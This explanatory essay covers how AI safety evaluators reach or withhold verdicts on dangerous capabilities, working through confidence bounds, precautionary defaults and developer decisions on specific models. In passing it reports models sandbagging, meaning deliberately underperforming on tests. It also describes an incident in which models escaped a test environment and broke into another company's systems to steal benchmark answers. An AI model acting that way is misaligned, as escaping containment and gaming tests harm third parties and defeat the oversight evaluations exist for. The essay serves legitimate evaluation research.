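# When AI safety evaluators should decline to give a verdict on a model

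## What a capability verdict is and how it can be wrong

Developers usually test a powerful new AI model before releasing it to see whether it can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. Researchers call these tests dangerous capability evaluations. After testing, the evaluator gives a verdict that the capability is present, that it is absent, or that the evidence does not settle the question.

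Suppose a model attempts a hard hacking task 20 times and fails every time. The developer plans to release the model in a few days and asks the evaluator whether the capability is absent. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts would still fail all 20 in about 36% of such tests, and a real attacker can make far more than 20 attempts. The evaluator may also have given the model worse tools than an attacker would. The test therefore gives the evaluator some evidence about the model, but perhaps not enough to say whether the capability is absent.

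### Who runs the tests, and what a threshold triggers

Developers run many of these evaluations themselves. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how a developer could argue that a model is safe, lists evaluation teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, along with the independent organisation METR. Governments also have their own testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes OpenAI's own capability assessment and tests of the model's behaviour by AISI and Apollo Research, another independent group. Outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, which can make their results less rigorous (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026).

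Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model would enable the worst harms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), gives the example of an amateur who builds a bioweapon with a model's help. Evaluators cannot let that happen, but they can use a proxy task, such as checking whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. In more demanding proxy tasks, evaluators give the model tools and let it attempt the steps of an attack, or compare how people perform with and without the model's help.

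Developers then compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each area the company tracks. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. At "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI.

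These thresholds have been hard to apply. Shah and colleagues point out that someone has to decide what it means to "meaningfully" increase a person's ability to cause harm, and which weapons count. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it admitted that the levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It said that some of its models clearly came close to a threshold, but its staff could not tell whether the models had passed it.

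### Measurement, verdict and decision

Reports on evaluations often confuse the measurement, the verdict and the decision, which are better kept separate. The measurement is a number with an interval around it, here zero successes in 20 attempts and the range of true success rates compatible with that result. The top of that range, called the upper confidence bound, is about 14% at 95% confidence, because a model with a higher success rate would fail 20 times in a row less than 5% of the time. The verdict is the evaluator's statement that the capability is present, absent or undetermined. The decision is what somebody does next, such as releasing the model, restricting who can use it or testing it further.

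OpenAI's framework gives these jobs to different people. Staff compile the test results in a report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads it and can determine that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research if it needs more evidence. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

An evaluator can withhold the measurement, the verdict or the release recommendation and still give the other two. Someone who tests for biological risks may publish a verdict but keep the measurements secret, since the details could help an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluators sometimes withhold chemical and biological results entirely for this reason. An outside institute can publish a measurement and a verdict and leave the release decision to the developer. The evaluator with the 20 failures can report them, decline to call the capability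 absent, and still recommend a restricted release.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows how loosely a capability verdict can be connected to the decision about what to do with a model. In August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It was still testing Astra, but had already paused internal work on it wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. By early September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it still released the model, with stronger protections, as explained in its *Safety overview* (2026).

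### False "absent" and false "present"

A false "absent" verdict clears a model that has the dangerous capability. This error mostly harms people outside the company. In the biological case, it could harm a great many people, most of whom may never have used the model.

A false "present" puts safeguards on a model that did not need them, and the developer is the first to bear the burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of its size. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the early evidence about Astra and partly because of a security incident. It also estimated that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models themselves use to run. Astra did reach the threshold, so these measures had some benefit, but a false "present" would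 have imposed much the same burden on OpenAI without any.

Restrictions on models that are good at hacking can also hinder legitimate users who need AI to respond to attacks. In the July 2026 security incident, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

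Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that overlooking a model that pushes a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore want researchers to reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, which guard mainly against false alarms. A study should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, meaning it would miss an effect of that size no more than one time in 20. Their ranking seems right for mass-casualty weapons, but less obviously right for capabilities that defenders need as much as attackers do. It also runs against a developer's incentives, since a company that tests its own model is hurt at once by a false "present", while the harm from a false "absent" falls mostly on other people.

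### Why one success outweighs many failures

A model can do a task if it completes it even once, and it may still be able to do a task it fails. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

The success does need checking. In the Hugging Face incident the models were after the solutions to the cybersecurity test they were taking, and a high score with stolen answers would have been no evidence that they could solve the tasks. (The break-in was, of course, alarming evidence of hacking ability in its own right.)

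A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt or provided the right tools or extra training, which evaluators call elicitation. The model may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an evaluator has to assume before failed tests support the claim that a model cannot do something. The tests must cover all the capabilities that could lead to the harm, and the tasks must be realistic enough to predict the model's behaviour in actual use. Elicitation must also have brought the model close to its best possible performance, which assumes that it was not sandbagging. The elicitation requirement is especially difficult because, as Shah and colleagues note, there is always another way to improve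 a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which to stop.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the asymmetry between a success and a clean result. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can produce some harmful output at all, and the testing procedure gives a false alarm 1% of the time. A reproducible success then makes the odds that the model is capable about 100 times higher. A clean result hardly changes the odds, however many trials the tester runs, provided that the harmful output is very rare even in a capable model.

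Repeated failures to elicit a behaviour can be strong evidence about how often a model produces it. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts in which the model produces nothing harmful. If the model's rate of harmful output is either 1% or 0.5%, this result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

For this reason, ruling out a capability means showing, with a stated chance of error, that the model's ability is below the capability threshold, not that the model cannot do the task. The evaluator picks a tolerated rate, which is the highest success rate at which the capability still counts as absent, and checks whether the upper confidence bound is below it. Our 20 failures give an upper bound of 14%, so they do not rule out the capability at a tolerated rate of 5%. A lower tolerated rate requires more trials.

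Barnett and Thiergart accept a limited claim of this sort for misuse. They think that evaluators who are better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities could in principle show that those attackers would fail, but that current evaluations are extremely likely to miss things. The claim is also easier to defend when a model is far below the threshold. *Safety Cases* gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and asks developers to demonstrate a large margin of safety in case later tools make a model more dangerous.

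### Sampling error and validity error

Kaur is more optimistic about clean results than Barnett and Thiergart are, but they are largely worried about different kinds of error.

Sampling error comes from having too few trials, and it shrinks as the evaluator adds more. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) compares two clinical trials of the same drug. In both, patients who take the drug suffer bad outcomes at 0.82 times the rate of those who do not. In the trial with 500 patients, the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.18. The drug might help a great deal or do some harm, so the trial is inconclusive. With 4,500 patients, the interval runs from 0.74 to 0.91, and the trial is positive. Researchers need about four times as many patients to halve the width of an interval.

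Validity error comes from a test that does not measure the ability in question. More trials make the result more precise but do not reduce this error. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from early AI hacking tests. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws known as buffer overflows. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools that let a model act. The model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

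Tests can exaggerate a danger too. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work. An evaluator who looked only at the protocols might have overestimated how much the models helped, though the trial does not show that they gave no help. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against reading "not significant" as "no effect", and recommend testing whether the effect lies within limits fixed in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations in general underestimate or overestimate the risk.

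The 14% bound for the 20 failures covers only sampling error, and it applies to this model with these tools on this task. It also doesn't account for what the evaluator already knew, for instance from older models or related tests. To use that knowledge, evaluators start with a prior, the probability they give a claim before the test, and update it with the results to get a posterior, the probability afterwards. Suppose an evaluator gives a 50% probability to the model never succeeding at the hacking task and 50% to it succeeding 20% of the time. After 20 failures, the probability of the 20% success rate drops to about 1%. If the alternative is instead a 2% success rate, its probability drops only to about 40%.

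Some people think the evaluator should always answer yes or no, because the developer needs something to act on and an open verdict leaves the judgement to someone who may know less. Others want a stated minimum of evidence for either answer, and a verdict of "insufficient evidence" when a test does not meet it. Those who are comfortable with priors would rather report a probability, using the model's other test results to estimate it. Others would tell the developer to wait and keep running the test until the results cross a boundary the evaluator set in advance.

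## The case for always giving a yes-or-no answer

People who want evaluators always to answer yes or no point out that the developer has to decide what to do with a finished model even if the test results are unclear. It can release the model with its current safeguards, add stronger ones or hold the model back. If the evaluator of the hacking task reports only that 20 failures are not enough evidence, somebody else has to decide what to make of them. That person is probably an executive who has not read the transcripts of the 20 attempts, does not know how much work went into elicitation, and has a launch date to meet. The executive's guess is likely to be worse than the evaluator's, even if the evaluator's is poor.

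An evaluator can also be unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability and still know what to recommend. Suppose that clearing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as putting unneeded safeguards on a harmless one. On average, the developer does better by adding safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. An evaluator who puts the probability at 10% is unsure whether the capability is present, but can confidently say that the model needs safeguards. More testing is useful only if it might bring the probability below 1%.

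This argument is about the decision, but a verdict is a statement of fact, and it can be right to treat a model as dangerous even when it is probably harmless. Defenders of yes-or-no answers therefore need a rule for turning uncertainty into an answer. The usual rule is a precautionary default, under which the developer treats a capability as present until someone has ruled it out. The evaluator then only has to say whether the tests have ruled the capability out, which always has a yes-or-no answer.

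Under this rule, the 20 failures lead to stronger safeguards. Twenty attempts are too few to rule out the capability at a tolerated rate of 5%, so a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards has to pay for a longer test. That incentive may be the best thing about the rule, because otherwise a developer gains from running a short test with poor tools, which finds little.

### How developers apply the default

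Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. As Anthropic described its policy in May 2025, a model needed the next level of safeguards if it reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. The policy also allowed the company to apply a higher level than it was sure the model needed.

These rules change often. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it said it would revise the framework.

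OpenAI's handling of Astra followed the same logic as Anthropic's 2025 rule. OpenAI began monitoring every use of the model with tools after its "cannot rule out" announcement of 7 August, and *Path to Astra* gave the firm "yes" only on 1 September. Stronger protections were therefore in place for more than three weeks before the company had a settled verdict, which is how the default is supposed to work.

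The default depends on what counts as ruling a capability out. Anthropic uses "rule-out" tests, which a dangerous model ought to pass, and "rule-in" tests, which are harder and give positive evidence of danger. A model that fails a rule-out test is below the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be above it. On one pair of virology tasks, Anthropic counts a score below 50% as ruling the capability out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. It requires more evaluation for scores in between, even though the decision about safeguards is still yes or no.

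### Two precautionary classifications in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under the ASL-3 safeguards. These safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards.

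The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Every participant still made mistakes that would have ruined their plan.

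Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was about 2.5 times, which is below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the capability out. That was sensible with groups this small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of almost 2.9 times.

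Other results supported the same conclusion. Opus 4 scored 83% on one of the two virology tasks, above the rule-in threshold, and 72% on the other. Deloitte's experts thought the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic did not apply the default to every unclear score. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 55% and about 64% on the virology tasks, both in the middle zone. Its uplift was 1.70 times, and Deloitte's experts found it clearly weaker than Opus 4. Based on the combined evidence, Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under the lower level of safeguards.

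The stronger safeguards were fairly easy to apply by then. Anthropic had started preparing them after its previous model, partly to get practice before it needed them. They included classifiers, separate models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic said the classifiers needed only a moderate amount of extra computing power, though they sometimes blocked legitimate requests. It also said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

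OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI admitted it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who thought releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

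The test results were mixed. On questions about fixing laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but lower than the median expert, who got 42%. It did no better than those models on a set of virology questions. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought that it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but that some of its errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

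OpenAI's main reason for caution was that its previous models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model was only slightly better than the last, but several small improvements could together take a model past the threshold. This is a good reason to have a default, because a developer that asks only whether each new model is much more dangerous than its predecessor can answer no every time and still end up with one far more dangerous than the first.

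*Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. But a precautionary answer can become permanent. OpenAI gave its next major model, GPT-5, the same classification in almost the same words, again without definitive evidence. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to fund the research that would settle the question.

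Both companies also told readers that they had not established the capability, which amounts to an insufficient-evidence verdict. A defender of yes-or-no answers can reply that this admission did not change the safeguards, but it did change what outsiders could learn. Anyone who saw only the label "High" would have thought OpenAI had found the capability.

### How Anthropic decided on Claude Opus 4.6

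By early 2026, Anthropic faced a harder case with its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Such a model could speed up AI development so much that people couldn't assess the risks in time, or could do serious damage if it pursued goals of its own.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model passed most of the automated tests the company used to rule this capability out. One test required speeding up a piece of code 100-fold. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with Anthropic's standard tools and 427-fold with an experimental set. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. On a set of small research projects, a score below 0.60 would have ruled the capability out, and the model scored 0.61. It failed a few tests, including one on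 building a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use the automated tests to rule the capability out.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff instead. It asked them whether three months of work on better tools would probably turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. The company then contacted the five who had said yes. It reports that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, which brought the final count to zero out of 16.

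Anthropic had some reason to follow up with the five who said yes, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, for instance that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But the system card describes no follow-up with the eleven who said no, some of whom may also have misunderstood the threshold. If a company rechecks only the yeses, the number of yeses can only fall. Anthropic had also not decided beforehand how many yeses would matter. It said only that it would expect many of them, from most parts of the company, if a model had reached the threshold, so even the original five might not have changed the outcome.

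Besides the survey, Anthropic had evidence from staff who had seen Opus 4.6 fail at real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Staff also complained that it lost track of large codebases and was bad at revising its plans. An internal team reviewed and criticised the case for a "no". Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. In the same system card, Anthropic places the model in a "gray zone" and says the case for ruling out the capability is weaker than for any earlier model.

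This is almost the reverse of what happened with Opus 4 in 2025, when Anthropic would not rule the capability out even though the model scored below the line for acceptable uplift. In 2026, Anthropic answered no about a model that scored above most of the lines for ruling a capability out. Both judgements may have been correct, but Anthropic reached neither by applying a fixed rule to the scores.

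The "no" had few practical consequences. A "yes" would have required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic wrote a report to that standard anyway and published it on 10 February, shortly after the launch. It had promised such a report for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its safety measures would not depend on such a subjective judgement. For someone who cares mainly about safeguards, the default worked well. But the precautions had little to do with the yes-or-no answer, and people who read only that answer would have come away with more confidence than Anthropic had.

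### When the next safeguards are missing or too expensive

Treating a capability as present when it can't be ruled out protects people only if the developer has a response ready. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready when it released Opus 4. For its next threshold in AI research, AI R&D-5, the Opus 4.6 system card says the company expects to need much stronger safeguards but has not yet worked them out in detail. If Anthropic could not rule out that level, it would have no agreed list of measures to apply. It could still stop, which would be safe but very expensive.

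Other developers have the same problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. They found that companies tend to promise future safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, and that most use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

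Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has applied its written safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary written the week after that system's launch, criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had implemented the security controls its framework requires at the "High" level. The commentary adds that the standard is too vague for anyone outside the company to disprove a claim to have met it.

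Safeguards can also cause more expense and delay than a company is willing to accept. In August 2026, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security requirements. A significant number of its computing jobs involving Astra were still on hold, as was its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI accepted these setbacks, but a company that is short of money or falling behind its competitors might not. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the company might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Competition weakens a default that has this kind of exception.

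Defenders of yes-or-no answers can reply that an insufficient-evidence verdict is no better here. It does not create safeguards either, and a company that will not take precautions after a "yes" is unlikely to take them after a "don't know". This seems right, but the consequences of a "yes" can also affect the verdict. If the only available precaution is to cancel the release, an evaluator who can say only yes or no will be under great pressure to find that the capability is absent.

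It is hard to tell whether this has already happened. Anthropic was also unsure whether Opus 4.6 could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources, a threshold that would have required the still stricter ASL-4 safeguards. It admitted that it was less confident in ruling this out than it would have liked, but it answered no. So when in doubt, Anthropic treated the capability in question as present in 2025, when the next safeguards were ready, and as absent in 2026, when the next ones were much more demanding. The second verdict has an innocent explanation, because the evidence did lean towards "absent". Experts who used Opus 4.6 to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus still averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18.

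### Replacing the tests that models pass

The other main objection is that developers can keep changing the test. A model fails a test for a dangerous capability, and the developer concludes that it is safe. A later model passes the same test, and the developer decides that the test was too easy to prove anything and builds a harder one. If this continues, no result will ever lead the developer to conclude that a model is dangerous.

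Anthropic's "creative biology" questions test unusual knowledge of how to engineer harmless organisms, as a rough proxy for designing new weapons. Biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the full test. Anthropic thinks a model with a low score would be unable to help design such weapons, but finds it unclear what score should count as passing. It recognises that a series of gradual improvements could hide the crossing of a threshold, so it does not treat the test as strong evidence for ruling out the capability.

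Before testing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI removed trivial tasks from its hacking challenges and added more recent ones. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set. OpenAI also ran its older models on the new challenges, and ChatGPT agent did about as well as they did. But a comparison with older models does not show how far any of them is from the threshold. If a developer makes the test harder and keeps the same pass mark, a model can score further below it without being any less capable.

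Developers often have good reasons to replace a test. Most early tests measure something an attacker would need but that isn't enough for an attack. For example, anyone able to build a virus could answer basic questions about viruses, but many people who can answer them may still lack the laboratory skills to build one. So it is reasonable to treat a model's failure on one of these tests as strong evidence of safety and a pass as a reason to look more closely.

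It matters which safeguards apply while the developer investigates. Under a strict default, the stronger safeguards apply once the model passes the last test that could have ruled out the capability, and the developer can remove them if the model then fails a harder test. A developer that keeps the old safeguards until the harder test is ready has reversed the default, even if it still calls its approach precautionary.

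Developers can also say in advance what result would count as a "yes". Anthropic did something like this in a trial with 20 molecular biologists, some of whom used a Claude model to design new biological procedures. Before the trial, it registered that it would need both a significant difference between the groups and some participants who fully succeeded. Participants who used the model scored about twice as high as those who didn't, but the graders did not broadly consider any single plan likely to succeed.

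A threshold set in advance is of little use if the developer changes it later. In earlier rounds of the virus protocol trial, Anthropic treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors as an important sign of growing capability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after experts advised that this better reflected how hard it is to carry out a protocol in a real laboratory. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 errors, but a later model whose users averaged three would meet the old threshold and not the new one.

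## The case for a minimum of evidence and a third verdict

If evaluators write down before a test how much evidence each verdict needs, the threshold is harder to move later. People who favour a third verdict want such a standard for "absent" as well as "present".

Under the usual rule, the evaluator chooses the number of trials and the tolerated rate, p0, before testing. After the test, the evaluator works out the range of true success rates compatible with the results. The verdict is "absent" if the whole range lies below p0 and "present" if the whole range lies above it. If p0 falls inside the range, the evidence is insufficient.

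*REACT to NHST* (Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues, 2023) proposes the same rule for scientific research in general. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) applies the "absent" part of the rule to AI.

A third answer lets the evaluator limit both kinds of error at once. With the 20 hacking attempts and a tolerated rate of 5%, an evaluator who has to answer yes or no might say "absent" only if every attempt fails. A model with a success rate just above 5% would still have a 36% chance of an "absent" verdict, and a model just below 5% would have a 64% chance of a "present" one. With only 20 attempts and two answers, the evaluator can reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other. *Agnostic tests can control the type I and type II errors simultaneously* (Coscrato, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) shows that a test with a third outcome can keep both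 below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

Withholding a verdict is also a kind of error, since the model's success rate is either above p0 or not. But *Interpretable hypothesis tests* (2019) points out that people know when they have made this error, but not when they have given a false "absent" or "present" verdict.

### How many failures it takes to say "absent"

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt. It then fails n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound after n failures is the success rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

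(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 20 hacking failures, this gives 13.9%.

With more than about 30 trials the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not occur in a clinical trial. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule to reviewers who come across claims such as "the drug was safe", though it also tells them to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

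The bound is the worst case that still fits the data, and the true rate may be much lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some side effects look more common than they are. Likewise, 13.9% is not the evaluator's best guess about the hacking model.

Solving the equation for n gives the number of clean trials, meaning trials without a single success, that an evaluator needs to rule out a given rate:

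n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p0), rounded up

At 95% confidence, ruling out a 5% success rate takes 59 clean trials, ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Raising the confidence level adds fewer trials than lowering the tolerated rate. Ruling out a 1% rate at 99% confidence takes 459 clean trials.

A test of 20 attempts therefore can't produce an "absent" verdict at a tolerated rate of 5%, even if the model fails every time. It can still produce a "present" verdict if the model succeeds four times or more. The evaluator and the developer can both work this out before testing begins, including that an "absent" verdict requires at least 59 attempts.

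These numbers assume that the trials are independent, but trials often are not. Many test sets contain groups of similar prompts built from the same template, and a model that fails on one tends to fail on the others. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the evaluator should divide the number of prompts by 1.9, so 299 prompts count as only about 157 independent ones. When an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the model's last answer, Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial because it could have gone differently from the start.

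Under the rule, a model that succeeds once in 299 trials also gets a verdict of "insufficient evidence" at a tolerated rate of 1%, because the compatible rates run from about 0.02% to 1.6%. The success proves that the model can do the task, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, but not that it does so more than 1% of the time. An evaluator should report the success prominently whatever the verdict. For some tasks one success may be too many, but then the tolerated rate is zero, and no number of failures could justify a verdict of "absent".

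### Where the tolerated rate comes from

Company policies rarely supply a tolerated rate. Shah and colleagues note that turning an abstract threshold into a set of tests takes an enormous amount of threat modelling. The evaluator then has to turn the threshold into a number.

The number should depend on how many tries a misuser gets. At a 1% success rate, someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

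An evaluator can also work backwards from the overall chance of success they would tolerate. To keep an attacker with 100 tries below a 5% chance of success, the success rate per try has to be below about 0.05%, and ruling out a higher rate takes 5,841 clean trials. That is about 58 trials for every try the attacker gets, and the ratio is the same for any large number of tries. An evaluator who would accept a 50% chance that the attacker succeeds would need only 433 clean trials.

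The calculation assumes that attackers can recognise a success and can keep going after a failure. This is realistic for someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer, where failed attempts take little time or effort. It is less realistic for an attack on a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. In a laboratory, one attempt might take weeks, and a novice might not know what went wrong. So a tolerated success rate of 1% per attempt could be much too high for finding software flaws but quite strict for growing a virus.

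### Why a harmless model often gets no verdict

A test needs at least 299 trials to rule out a 1% success rate, and at that length it does so only if the model never succeeds. Suppose a model's true rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the tolerated 1%. It has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials, in which case the evaluator will withhold a verdict even though the correct one is "absent".

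A test's power is the chance that it reaches the right verdict. The table gives the chance of each verdict in a test of 299 trials with a tolerated rate of 1%. The evaluator answers "absent" after no successes, "insufficient evidence" after one to six, and "present" after seven or more.

| True success rate | "Absent" | "Insufficient evidence" | "Present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 26% | under 1% |
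| 0.2% | 55% | 45% | under 1% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 78% | under 1% |
| 1% | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 2% | under 1% | 61% | 39% |
| 5% | under 1% | under 1% | 99% |

Serious errors are rare, as the rule was designed to ensure. But the test gives no verdict on most models whose rates are within a factor of two of the threshold, including 61% of those that succeed twice as often as the threshold allows.

The remedy is a longer test that tolerates a few successes. With 473 trials, the evaluator can say "absent" after as many as one success and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. With 628 trials the limit is two successes, and with 773 it is three. For the model with a true rate of 0.2%, the chance of an "absent" verdict rises from 55% with 299 trials to 76%, 87% and 93% with these longer tests. The evaluator has to choose the length in advance. Extending a 299-trial test to 473 after seeing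 one success gives the model a second chance to pass, which raises the error rate above 5%.

No fixed number of trials is enough to reach a verdict reliably on a model exactly at the threshold. Coscrato and colleagues show that the chance of a correct verdict there cannot exceed the error limit. If the limit is 5% for each error, the evaluator will withhold a verdict on such a model at least 90% of the time, even after a million trials. More trials only narrow the range of success rates around the threshold at which the evaluator usually withholds a verdict. The UK's AI Security Institute takes a similar view, though without the statistics. It thinks the argument that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous works well for weak models but deserves less confidence as test results approach the threshold.

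A minimum standard that limits only the two errors is therefore too weak. Coscrato and colleagues describe a test that ignores the data. An evaluator could answer at random, giving "absent" 5% of the time, "present" 5% of the time, and "insufficient evidence" otherwise, and would be useless despite staying within both error limits. The standard should also require a minimum power. For example, a model with a fifth of the tolerated rate should have at least an 85% chance of being cleared.

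The idea that a negative result needs a powerful test is old. Izbicki and colleagues quote the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who thought researchers could accept a hypothesis only if their test had a large chance, "say .95 or greater", of detecting an appreciable error in it.

It is easy to run enough trials for adequate statistical power when each trial is a short question that software can grade. It is much harder when each trial is a long hacking task graded by experts, or a person spending two days planning with a model's help. Nobody is going to recruit 628 participants for each new model. A strict minimum will therefore usually produce "insufficient evidence" on the most realistic tests, and a developer that wants a clear verdict may prefer less realistic tests that are easier to run. This seems to me the rule's most serious practical weakness, because extra precision is of little use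 if the test measures the wrong thing.

### Testing several capabilities at once

Developers test for many dangerous capabilities. Whether an evaluator has to raise the standard of evidence depends on what they want to claim.

Suppose an evaluator gives a separate verdict on each of ten capabilities, and the developer drops the safeguards for every capability judged "absent". If the model's true rate is 1% on all ten tasks, each test has about a 5% chance of a false "absent". If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false "absent" is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

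The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of claims, so each of the ten tests may have only a 0.5% chance of error. The evaluator replaces 0.05 with 0.005 in the formula and needs 528 clean trials per capability instead of 299. That number grows slowly as the list gets longer, reaching 757 per capability for 100 capabilities.

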